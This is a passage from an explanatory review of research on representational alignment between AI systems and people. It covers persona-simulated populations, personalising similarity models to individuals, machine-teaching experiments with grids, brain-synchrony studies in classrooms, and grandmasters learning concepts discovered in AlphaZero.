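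In the second task, Murthy and colleagues put Marti and colleagues' similarity questions to up to 1,800 simulated people per model. They used the answers to estimate the probability that a word carries more than one concept in the population. The human values, which they credit to Marti and colleagues, are 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell well short of these values, and preference-trained models usually did worse than their counterparts without preference training. A few models without preference training reached the human values, although Murthy and colleagues write in their summary that none did.

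The human values used for comparison may be too low. Marti and colleagues' own results show a near-zero chance that any given word has only one concept, which would make the human values close to 1. The 2023 and 2024 papers don't explain the difference. If the higher values are right, the models that seemed to reach human diversity fell short of it.

The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as much as real people do, but they didn't fall into groups, such as one that consistently judged by habitat and another that judged by shape. Personas added less diversity than unrelated or shuffled sentences did, which suggests that the model was responding to any change in its input and not to the persona itself. There were exceptions, such as the word "skin", for which some models gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who mostly chose light tones.

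### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these two tasks on the strongest models of 2026, but related tests point to the same conclusion. Weatherhead and Belbasis (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave personas to four models and compared the resulting populations with people. The simulated populations reproduced the variation among people on personality questionnaires but not on reasoning tasks, so a persona can evidently change how a model describes itself without changing how it solves a problem. One of the reasoning tasks was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In three of the seven runs, the simulated people gave some of the tempting answers, but 49–85% of them still got full marks, compared with under 10% of real people.

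The same happened with creative writing. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a 2026 study of metaphors, found that every simulated pool of writers was less diverse than every human pool. Raising the temperature increased diversity up to a point, but made the writing less fluent.

Of the newer tests, the one that comes closest to testing concepts used word associations. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) used 25 sensitive concepts, such as "addiction" and "gender", for which people had each given the first three words that came to mind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, did the same task 20 times per concept. A second program turned each set of three words into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer to the average person's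 than people's answers were to each other.

A model can produce this result without any information about individuals, so the result does not establish individual alignment. Suppose that people's points scatter around a centre at an average squared distance of V. The average squared distance between two random people is 2V, because both deviate from the centre, while the average squared distance between a person and a model at the centre is V. Durstewitz's measure is proportional to squared distance, so a model that had learned only the average would produce this result. The other finding, that distances between people varied about 3.4 times as much as distances between the model's own answers, fits this explanation. But Durstewitz asked the model the same question every time, without personas, so the test measured how it answers by default and not how far it could adapt.

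### Fitting a model to one person

To count as matching a particular user, a model would have to predict that user's judgments better than the average of people's judgments does, including judgments that weren't used to fit it. It should also predict them better than a model fitted to someone else. Otherwise, the fitting may have corrected a general fault in the model without capturing anything specific to the user.

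The amount of data this takes can be surprisingly small. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people. The method describes every item with eight numbers that are the same for everyone, and every person with four numbers estimated from a few of their judgments. The person's numbers determine how much weight each of the item's numbers gets. Someone might give more weight than most to how trustworthy a face looks, for example. Higashi then predicted that person's other judgments:

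| Judgment | Data from each person | Prediction from the average | Personal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which faces seem alike in personality (correlation) | About 35 arrangements of 3–8 faces | 0.295 | 0.338 |
| Odd one out of three faces (share correct) | 20 choices | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Attractiveness of faces (correlation) | 20 ratings | 0.590 | 0.622 |
| Appeal of artworks (correlation) | 100 ratings | 0.432 | 0.554 |
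| Appeal of artworks, students in Japan and China (correlation) | 100 ratings | 0.473 | 0.501 |

Twenty judgments are enough only because the method has already learned from many other people how people tend to differ. The gains for faces are small, but a person's own judgments are also noisy. In the first row, using one half of a person's arrangements to predict the other half was less accurate (0.309) than the personal prediction.

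The gain is largest for artworks because some people's tastes are the opposite of the average. Most raters in the first group preferred figurative art, but 28% fell on the other side of the main dimension along which tastes varied, so the average gets the direction of their preference wrong. The students, who rated some of the same works, showed much less of this reversal, so the 28% describes the first group of raters, not people in general.

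Taste is also different from representation, so only the first two rows of the table, which concern similarity, bear on representational alignment. In those rows, giving different weights to shared dimensions was enough. This is encouraging for personalisation, because a system could keep one set of dimensions for everyone and adjust the weights for each user. Whether this holds for concepts such as "justice" or "finch" is unknown, since the similarity data were all about faces. Higashi also devised the analysis after seeing some of the data.

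Demographic facts are a poor substitute for a person's judgments. In one of Higashi's datasets, the four numbers predicted well whether someone preferred male or female faces, but they identified which of four groups (by sex and sexual orientation) the person belonged to only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Durstewitz found that people further apart in age differed more in their word associations for 10 of 25 social and economic concepts, but the correlations were never much above 0.2. This may partly explain why Murthy and colleagues' personas had so little effect.

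Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, collected more data from far fewer people. Eight participants each spent up to 45 minutes arranging 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together, which gives a distance for every pair. The researchers then adapted DreamSim, a program trained on many people's similarity judgments, which describes each image with a list of 1,792 numbers. For person k, the similarity of images i and j became

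S(i, j) = cos(w × e(i), w × e(j))

where e is an image's list of numbers and w is a list of personal weights that multiplies it number by number. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A penalty kept the weights close to 1, so the program departed from the average only where the person's judgments justified it.

On photographs left out of the fitting, the model's correlation with the person's own judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and it rose for all eight people. Part of that gain could come from adapting DreamSim to these particular photographs, which would improve the match with anyone's judgments. But people whose judgments resembled each other also got similar personal models (a correlation of 0.77 across pairs of people), which suggests that the weights did capture personal differences.

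The same study shows that a model can match its users' judgments better on average without capturing how those users differ. Chong and colleagues also had a program for each participant that predicted their brain activity, and they retrained it on similarity judgments. Retraining on ordinary DreamSim raised the average match with each person's judgments from 0.192 to 0.287, but the retrained programs still didn't reflect which people judged alike and which did not. Only the programs retrained on personal similarity did, and they also matched best, at 0.377.

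### Definitions and life stories

A language model's users supply text, so inferring their concepts from what they write would be more practical than asking them to arrange photographs. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, including "plant", "jacket" and "game", in 100–150 characters each. A program turned each definition into a point, as in the word-association study. The researchers then calculated two quantities for each concept. *Sharedness* is 1 minus the average distance between two people's definitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". *Idiosyncrasy* is the share of the variation in these distances that comes from some people being far from everyone else, rather than from particular pairs being far apart. It equals 2τ² / (2τ² + σ²), where τ² is the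 variance between people and σ² is the remaining variance, and it ranged from 0.65 to 0.73.

Durstewitz and Buehler take the high idiosyncrasy as evidence that people hold stable personal concepts, which seems too strong. Each person defined each concept only once, and an odd sentence is far from all 124 others whether it expresses a lasting view or a moment's carelessness. Asking the same people again a month later would distinguish the two.

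In their other, more informative test, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of a concept. For "plant", the options were a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition, and this was right 63.0% of the time. Using a different participant's definition was right 60.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a stranger's definition provides 10.6 of the 13 points above chance, and the person's own definition adds 2.4, a real but very small gain (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.0 points). People repeated their own choices 89% of the time, so one short definition misses much of what determines those choices. Longer or less dictionary-like answers might predict them better.

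*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether language models could use the first half of a person's autobiography to predict how they would respond to situations in the second half. The 14 subjects include Saint Augustine, Rousseau and the Jamaican nurse Mary Seacole, and the full books run from about 25,000 to 423,000 words. A pipeline of language models condensed each first half into a profile of roughly 5,000 words about how the person reasons, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made predictions from the profile. A panel of language models scored the predictions from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (a prediction of the specific outcome). Gulaya calls the result *representational accuracy*, meaning how well a system captures one person's way of interpreting things. The scores measure how well the model predicts behaviour, not how similar its concepts are to the person's, so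 they are only indirect evidence of representational alignment.

The correct profile raised the average score by 0.35 points over no information. A randomly chosen other subject's profile raised it by 0.15, so nearly half of the benefit did not depend on having the right person. Deliberately mismatched profiles lowered the score by 0.25. For the nine subjects about whom the model had the least knowledge, the profile and a list of facts from the book together added 0.89 points. Their average started at no more than 2, so it still ended below 3, the score for the right general area but the wrong outcome. Part of the gain came from less hedging, which fell from 41% of responses to under 1%, because a refusal automatically scores 1. On questions that only required remembering a fact, the profile sometimes made the answers worse.

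Gulaya describes the test as a prototype. It has no living subjects who could say whether a prediction was right, its judges are language models, and one of the systems it compares is Gulaya's own. The autobiographies are polished accounts written for publication, unlike the requests and half-finished thoughts that users type in a chat. A profile built from chat messages might record only what the user wanted that week, or might make the model more agreeable without making it more accurate.

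These attempts at personalisation show that a system can predict some of what is particular to an individual, from as few as 20 judgments in a narrow domain such as faces. None gave participants the models fitted to their own judgments, so they don't show whether a person would understand an explanation better, or make a better decision, if the system explaining it used a model of their concepts.

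## Machine teachers that see the task as the student does

Experts are not always good teachers. A lecturer may pick an example that other specialists find perfect but that misleads a beginner, because the beginner groups the material differently. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student learns more from an expert who organises the subject differently or from a less expert teacher who organises it as the student does. They mention massive open online courses, which gave anyone access to lectures from top universities but often produced worse results than ordinary courses with local teachers.

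This question is hard to answer with human teachers, because their knowledge of a subject and their way of organising it develop together. Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore built an artificial lesson in which they could set the two separately. The published version, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2025), calls this set-up GRADE.

### How the lesson works

The student's task is to classify the cells of a square grid. In one layout each column is a class, and in the other each quarter of the grid is a class. The teacher is a program that has a label for every cell. It calculates the centre of each class, uses it to choose one example per class, and reveals the labels of those examples. The student then has to label all the other cells. In the simulations the student is also a program, and it gives each cell the label of the nearest revealed cell.

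An item's position on the grid is its representation. To misalign the teacher, the researchers swap cells on the teacher's grid but not the student's, so an item in the top left corner of the student's grid may be near the bottom of the teacher's. They measure alignment with RSA, using the distances between cells on each grid.

The teacher's error rate is the probability that it has the wrong label for a cell. The researchers vary the error rate by changing labels and vary alignment by swapping cells. Neither change affects the other, so they can combine any error rate with any degree of alignment. A misaligned teacher with an error rate of zero reveals only correct labels, but its examples may be in unhelpful places on the student's grid.

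### A lesson with four items

A small example shows how a mistaken teacher can do better than one that makes no mistakes. Items A and B are red, and C and D are blue. Each teacher has its own ordering of the items and reveals the outermost item of each colour in that ordering, which is a simpler rule than GRADE's. The student copies the label of the nearest revealed item.

| | Faultless teacher | Mistaken teacher |
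|---|---|---|
| Teacher's order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Student's order | A, C, B, D | A, B, C, D |
| Teacher's wrong labels | None | B, labelled blue |
| Alignment | 0.4 | 1 |
| Revealed items | A (red), D (blue) | A (red), D (blue) |
| Student's other labels | C red, B blue | B red, C blue |
| Correct labels | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

GRADE scores only the items the teacher did not reveal, so the difference would be even larger under GRADE, with scores of 0 out of 2 and 2 out of 2.

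The second teacher's mistake about B does no harm because the teacher doesn't reveal B, and the mistake doesn't change which items it does reveal. A mistake about A would have given the student a wrong label to copy. Under GRADE's own rule, even the mistake about B would matter, because the teacher would reveal the middle one of the items it labels blue. Those are B, C and D, so it would reveal C instead of D, and B would be equally close to a red and a blue example.

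The first student's difficulty comes partly from the student's own order, in which the colours alternate, so no choice of one red and one blue example leads to four correct labels. If a teacher who knew this order revealed A and C, the student would get three right. Revealing any three items would do no better, because the fourth would always be next to an item of the other colour. To get all four right, the student would have to memorise every label or learn to see the items in a different order. GRADE's experiments with single students avoid this problem because the student's grid always keeps each class together.

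### The experiment with 480 people

In the simulations, students of a well-aligned teacher that made a few errors sometimes did better than students of a misaligned teacher that made none. When teachers had the same error rate, more alignment was always better, as long as that rate was not too high.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then replaced the simulated students with 480 people recruited online in the United States. Half saw a 6-by-6 grid of blank cells. The others saw a 7-by-7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs, which differed in nine features such as neck length and were arranged with similar ones near each other. The two kinds of grid, two layouts of classes and six levels of alignment made 24 conditions, with 20 people in each. Participants saw the teacher's examples and labelled the rest of the grid, earning a bonus for correct answers.

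An increase of 0.1 in alignment was associated with 2.1 percentage points more correct labels on the blank grid (p = 0.054) and 1.4 points more on the dinosaur grid (p = 0.037). The evidence is fairly weak, as only the dinosaur result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The results for individual layouts vary a good deal:

| Correlation between alignment and accuracy | Quarters | Columns |
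|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Only the correlations of 0.91 and 0.86 are statistically significant, and each of the four correlations is based on only six averages, one for each level of alignment. The researchers found the results for the column layouts less clear, because the best-aligned teachers did not reliably rank in the expected order. They suspect that people do not expect classes to form columns. Several participants filled in the grid with tile-like patterns instead of copying the nearest label. A teacher may therefore share a student's arrangement of the items and still mispredict how the student will generalise from an example.

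People did about as well with a faultless teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with a teacher whose error rate was 0.4 and alignment was 0.8. However, all the teachers in the experiment were faultless, because testing every combination of error rate and alignment would have cost too much. To simulate errors, the researchers later changed some of the true labels at random and marked the same answers again.

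The effect of this re-marking is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a person labels a share a of the cells correctly, that the error rate is e, and that there are K classes. If every wrong label is equally likely, the new score is on average

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/(K − 1)

where the second term counts wrong answers that happen to match the changed label. With four classes and an error rate of 0.4, a score of 80% falls to 51%, and a score of 45% falls to 34%. Raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.8 adds only about 10 points on the blank grid, going by the average slope. The two teachers can therefore come out level only where people were getting less than half the grid right, or where alignment mattered more than it did on average.

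The re-marking also cannot show how people respond to a teacher who is wrong. One wrong label among the four revealed can mislead a student about a quarter of the grid. A student might also notice that two distant examples have the same label and stop trusting the teacher. Participants had no information about how reliable their teacher was, and the lesson ended before they could find out.

The experiment did not measure the participants' own representations either. It defined "alignment" as the match between the teacher's grid and the grid on the screen, which assumes that people organise the items by position. This is reasonable for blank cells, which differ only in position. But someone might organise the dinosaurs mainly by their necks, and a teacher with a perfect alignment score would then be misaligned with that person. GRADE provides evidence that examples work better when they suit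 the arrangement the student sees, but it does not test whether a model fitted to one person's concepts, like those in the previous section, would teach that person better.

### One teacher for many students

Teachers usually have to use the same examples for a whole class, whose students may organise the material differently. Sucholutsky and colleagues studied this only in simulation, with programs as both teachers and students. They shuffled the students' grids as well as the teachers', so some students had the same difficulty as the one who saw the colours alternate.

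Their matching procedure, GRADE-Match, first uses many simulated lessons to build a table of expected student accuracy for each combination of teacher error rate and student-teacher alignment. It then uses the table to assign each student to the available teacher expected to produce the highest student accuracy. The researchers compared it with random assignment, with giving everyone the most accurate teacher (as an online course might), and with the best possible assignment. The results below are for 1,000 students and 30 teachers with error rates of up to 0.5. The pass mark was 45%, and guessing would give about 17%.

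| Assignment | Average accuracy | Weakest tenth | Strongest tenth | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 17% | 52% | 9% |
| Most accurate teacher for everyone | 39% | 25% | 57% | 20% |
| GRADE-Match | 39% | 24% | 61% | 23% |
| Best possible | 49% | 36% | 71% | 54% |

GRADE-Match was no better on average than giving everyone the most accurate teacher. It mainly helped the strongest students, who presumably had a well-aligned teacher available. When the students came in clusters with similar grids, its average was one point higher than the most accurate teacher's.

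The best possible assignment did much better. Choosing the right teacher can therefore matter a great deal, but error rate and alignment do not predict well enough which teacher that is. One reason may be that two teachers can have the same alignment of 0.5 with a student when only one has misplaced exactly the items it goes on to reveal.

The researchers also simulated a teacher that adapts to its students. It tries 100 random sets of examples, predicts how every student would label the grid after seeing each set, and uses the set with the highest predicted average accuracy. This raised accuracy by up to 10 points for students whose grids were unlike those of the other students and teachers. The benefit depended on class size. A teacher that made no errors could teach a whole cluster of 50 similar students before adding more lowered the results, while teachers with higher error rates could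 teach fewer. When students in a large class had grids with many different arrangements, no single set of examples suited them all.

A machine teacher has an advantage here because it can give each student a separate lesson. But the simulated teacher also had a correct model of each student's grid, which a real system would have to infer from the student's answers.

### Students who come to resemble experts

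In GRADE, the student's representation stays fixed throughout the single lesson. Real students change how they organise a subject as they learn it, and a course is partly meant to cause this change. *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students* (Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2021) looked for this change in the brains of 20 undergraduates taking an introductory computer science course at Princeton.

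The students watched about three of the course's 21 hours of lectures in a brain scanner, over five sessions. In a sixth session they watched short summaries and then, still in the scanner, answered 16 exam questions aloud. All of them had scored zero on the same exam before the course, and their final scores ranged from 22 to 76 out of 100. Five graduate students with experience in computer science came for the last session only, and four of them completed the exam.

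The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For each 30-second segment of the lecture, they correlated the pattern of activity in a region of a student's brain with the average pattern of the other students. Unlike RSA, this method compares the patterns directly, which is possible because the scans can be lined up anatomically.

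Students whose brain activity patterns were closer to the class average during the lectures did better on the final exam. The correlation was 0.75 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and 0.62 in the angular gyrus, part of a network involved in memory and internally focused thought.

Students in the study scored higher on exam questions where their brain activity was closer to the experts' activity for the same question. The average correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23 in three of the eight regions, and there was no significant relation in the other five, including the hippocampus. This analysis compared each student's answers with that same student's other answers, so it does not show that students who think like experts get better marks than their classmates. *Inter-brain coupling reflects disciplinary differences in real-world classroom learning* describes the study roughly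 as if it did, reporting that students' alignment with the experts predicted their exam scores. The study's strong correlations all concern similarity to classmates, because the experts never watched the full lectures in the scanner.

Meshulam and colleagues also made a comparison closer to representational alignment. For each question, they measured how similar a student's activity was to the typical activity for each of the other 15 questions, giving a kind of map of how the topics relate. Students did better on questions where this map resembled the class's map, with correlations of up to 0.23. Resemblance to the experts' map did not predict how well students did. Four experts may be too few to give a reliable map. The researchers also suggest that experts may relate the topics differently because they know much more about the field, in which case a successful beginner would be a better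 model for other beginners.

Even the strong correlations don't show what causes what. Meshulam and colleagues give the example of conscientious students, who pay close attention to the lectures and also study hard at home. Their attention makes their brain activity follow the common pattern, but they would do well in the exam even if this alignment contributed nothing. Scores also correlated with alignment in the areas that first process sound (0.46) and vision (0.41), which would make sense if attention explains part of the correlation.

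Comparing each student only with themselves rules out this explanation for the exam results, because a student's diligence is the same for every question. The results also held when the researchers controlled for answer length. But the experts' patterns came almost entirely from good answers, since the researchers had removed the poor ones. A student who understood recursion would have been recalling and saying much the same things as the experts, and the similar brain activity may simply result from that. Nobody changed a student's alignment to see whether understanding followed, and the sample was 20 students on one course.

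In the course, learning might bring the student into alignment with the expert, whereas in GRADE the researchers set how closely the teacher is aligned with the student before the lesson. A teacher can do both, by starting from the student's way of seeing the subject and working towards the expert's. But a system that only fitted its examples to the student would fail the student who sees the colours alternate, because that student needs a different order. People can also learn from a system that organises its subject very differently from them, as chess grandmasters have from the program AlphaZero. Developers can also fit a system to its user in other respects, such as how confident its advice sounds.

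### Teachers and students in step

Other researchers have recorded brain activity in teachers and students at the same time. They usually measure neural synchronisation, which is how closely activity in two brains rises and falls together. This is further from representational alignment than Meshulam and colleagues' measures are. Two people's brain activity can synchronise because they hear the same voice or nod at the same moments, even if they organise the subject quite differently.

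Neural synchronisation tends to correlate with learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Neural Synchronization Predicting Learning Outcomes From Teaching-Learning Interaction*, combined 23 samples from 16 studies and found an average correlation of 0.44. Some of the samples measured synchronisation between students instead of between teacher and student, and in some the "learning outcome" was a rating of the interaction's quality. The correlation was higher where teacher and student took turns often (0.60, from only four samples) than where they rarely did (0.27). It was 0.46 for face-to-face teaching and about zero in the only two samples where teaching was not face-to-face.

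In a real classroom the relationship can be much weaker. For *A Rapid Cortical Learning Process Supporting Students' Knowledge Construction*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 21 students and their teachers during a graduate course, using caps that shine near-infrared light through the scalp to track blood oxygen. When students had recalled the material in small groups before the lecture, activity in one region of the teacher's brain correlated with activity in a different region of the students' brains 8 to 10 seconds later, but the correlation was only 0.054. According to the abstract, this synchronisation correlated with learning, but that correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

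The same study suggests that students who learn more do not always become more alike. Students learned more from recall and a lecture together than from a lecture alone, but the brain patterns that reflected the structure of the material varied more between students after recall than with the lecture alone. The two sets of patterns came from different brain regions, so the comparison is imperfect. The greater variation is consistent with students connecting the lecture to what each already knew.

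More synchronisation is not always better, either. In *Learning with others* (De Felice, Di Ciò and colleagues, 2025), 27 pairs of people from the same household taught each other facts about obscure things such as exotic animals. Better learning went with more synchronisation in a brain region linked to understanding other people when the two were looking at each other, but with less when they were both looking at the same object. The researchers suggest that people check that they understand each other when they look at each other, and take in new information when they look at the object. They leave open whether synchronisation helps people learn, results from behaviour that does, or reflects something else, such as motivation.

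To find out whether synchronisation causes learning, researchers would have to change synchronisation directly. A few have tried this by applying weak alternating currents of the same frequency to two people's heads. In one such experiment, people learned the intonation of a song better. The review *Applying interpersonal neuroscience for understanding classroom learning in students with ADHD* calls these results preliminary and the contribution of synchronisation to learning "largely speculative".

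There is better evidence that it helps when the teacher can see how the student is doing. In *Interbrain coupling during language learning contributes to learning outcomes*, Shamay-Tsoory, Markovich and colleagues (2025) had teachers train learners on words and plural forms in an unfamiliar language over two sessions. In one group, teacher and learner could communicate freely. In the other, the learner could see and hear the teacher through a one-way mirror, but the teacher could not see or hear the learner. Learners in the first group later recognised words and handled plurals faster. The mirror removed the feedback a teacher needs to adapt to a learner, but it also removed the learner's chance to ask questions and the motivation of having someone listen.

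## Chess grandmasters learning concepts from AlphaZero

In the grid lessons, students learned more when the teacher's arrangement resembled their own. In chess, a teacher that organises the game differently from its students may be useful. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. If some of that strength comes from concepts that people lack, a teacher that organised chess exactly as grandmasters do could not teach those concepts.

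In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They first posted the work as a preprint in October 2023.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes can detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

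### Finding a concept that has no name

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's preferences instead of labels. Before each move, AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search follows these suggestions several moves deep. The researchers compared the line of play the search rated best with an inferior line from the same search. If the better line follows a plan, it should contain something that is weaker or missing in the inferior line.

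They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, as linear probes do. They then looked for the list of weights v with the smallest total absolute size for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and the inferior line. (All-zero weights would satisfy this, so a solver also has to demand some minimum difference.) Suppose that a layer had only two units, with activations of (5, 2) and then (5, 3) along the better line, and (6, 1) and then (4, 1) along the inferior one. The first unit is lower at one depth and higher at the other, but the second is higher at both, so the weights (0, 1) work. Keeping the total small pushes most weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

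To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers searched two late layers of the network, where positions from AlphaZero's own games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer).

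### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of these directions represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another AI system, the student, could learn each concept from examples. They collected positions in which the inequality held throughout AlphaZero's chosen line and split them at random into training and test positions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that chose the same move as the later version, the teacher, in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training positions, then compared its moves with the teacher's on the test positions. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

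Training on a concept's examples improved the student's play on new examples of that concept much more than training on random positions did. It also improved the student's play on random positions more, so the student seems to learn good chess in general as well as the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of variation in the activations for each set of games. They tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from k of the human directions and, separately, from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the human reconstruction error minus the AlphaZero reconstruction error, and a concept passed only if AlphaZero's error was smaller for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving just under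 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty score shows only that a concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than of human games, because both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster might still understand a concept that scores as novel but seldom get a chance to use it.

### The study with four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried to solve new positions illustrating the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 positions, counting the repeats in the second phase. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases and never told the players which positions shared a concept.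 An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%.

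In one position from the first phase, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count means trading nine points of material for six. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn has advanced, but lost if it is still on its original square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four positions beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

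The players called the ideas clever and in some cases new, and said they were hard to spot even after seeing the solution. One player called a queen move in another of AlphaZero's plans useful, partly because it prepared for a later pawn breakthrough that was "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the positions for this concept have in common. They could relate the concept to known ones, such as control of space, but couldn't define it precisely.

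### How strong the evidence is

Schut and colleagues fairly call the human study a preliminary proof of concept. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly statistically significant, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A sign test comparing the 8 improvements with the 2 declines gives p = 0.11.

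Luck could also explain some of the individual scores. Someone who could solve a third of such positions and learned nothing would still improve by two or more out of 12, as the third grandmaster did, about one time in four. Luck is a less likely explanation for the first grandmaster's result. If that player could have solved the same five positions all along, there was only a 2% chance that the random split would put all five in the last phase.

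The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a player knows that the natural move is often wrong in this study and may look longer for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level always look for non-obvious moves. They could have tested that argument by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the AI student. The players also had more practice by the third phase, and the study didn't test whether they remembered anything later or won more games.

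### Later attempts to teach machine discoveries

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 1,155 people played a game simpler than chess. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added to or subtracted from their score. Going for immediate gains earned at most 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 gave access to links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had discovered the better strategy by trial and error. Players in later generations used scores to choose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then played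 on their own.

In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with programs, and in nine of these it lasted through every generation. The last generation in these populations, four steps removed from the programs, still scored 229 points more than the last all-human generation. Many people had evidently learned a general rule, because every network was new to the player and about 30–50% of people in each later generation described the strategy in writing. But the rule fits into one sentence (lose a little early to win more later), so it is far easier to pass on than AlphaZero's concepts.

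Putting a machine's strategy into words doesn't guarantee that people will learn it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Donald Michie's 1988 standard for an "ultra-strong" learning system, which must communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's own performance. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested this with a strategy for finding a faulty part in a circuit. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, an even split always leaves four, while separating one from the other seven usually leaves seven. A program learned the strategy, and 144 people then practised with feedback. Some also read an explanation written by language models, and others read a short one written by experts.

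Neither explanation helped significantly more than practice alone, either on circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, only the experts' explanation helped with circuits. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The experts had kept to the central rule, while the language models' explanation was longer, and AI judges had rated it highly. People who get as much practice as the control group did may have little use for a long explanation of a simple task.

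Language models can also describe why a chess program prefers a move, though in terms that people already have. For Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, a motif is a property that a position either has or lacks, such as a lead in material. Their method, BinProp, has a language model propose motifs and keeps those that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. It then selects the motifs that best distinguish what follows a strong move from what follows a weaker one. The motifs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 29.6% on unseen positions, against 3.1% when the model simply suggested motifs for each position. (The score is a motif's accuracy on the worst of three groups of positions, so a motif that is always present scores zero.)

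Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanation to the simpler one in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error includes an even split. The study did not test whether the explanations improved the players' chess. Most of the models' collections of concepts included a lead in material and the advantage of having two bishops, which any club player knows. The method doesn't check whether the chess program uses these ideas.

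Go provides a longer record of people learning from machines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured "tension", or how strongly the fate of each area of the board depended on the others. Tension rose sharply after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat a leading professional in 2016, bringing human games closer to those of a strong Go program. Professionals did not become more machine-like in simpler habits, such as how far they play from the previous move, so copying such habits is unlikely to explain the change. However, tension had started to rise around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and there is no comparison group of professionals who never studied with AI.

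### How different a teacher should be

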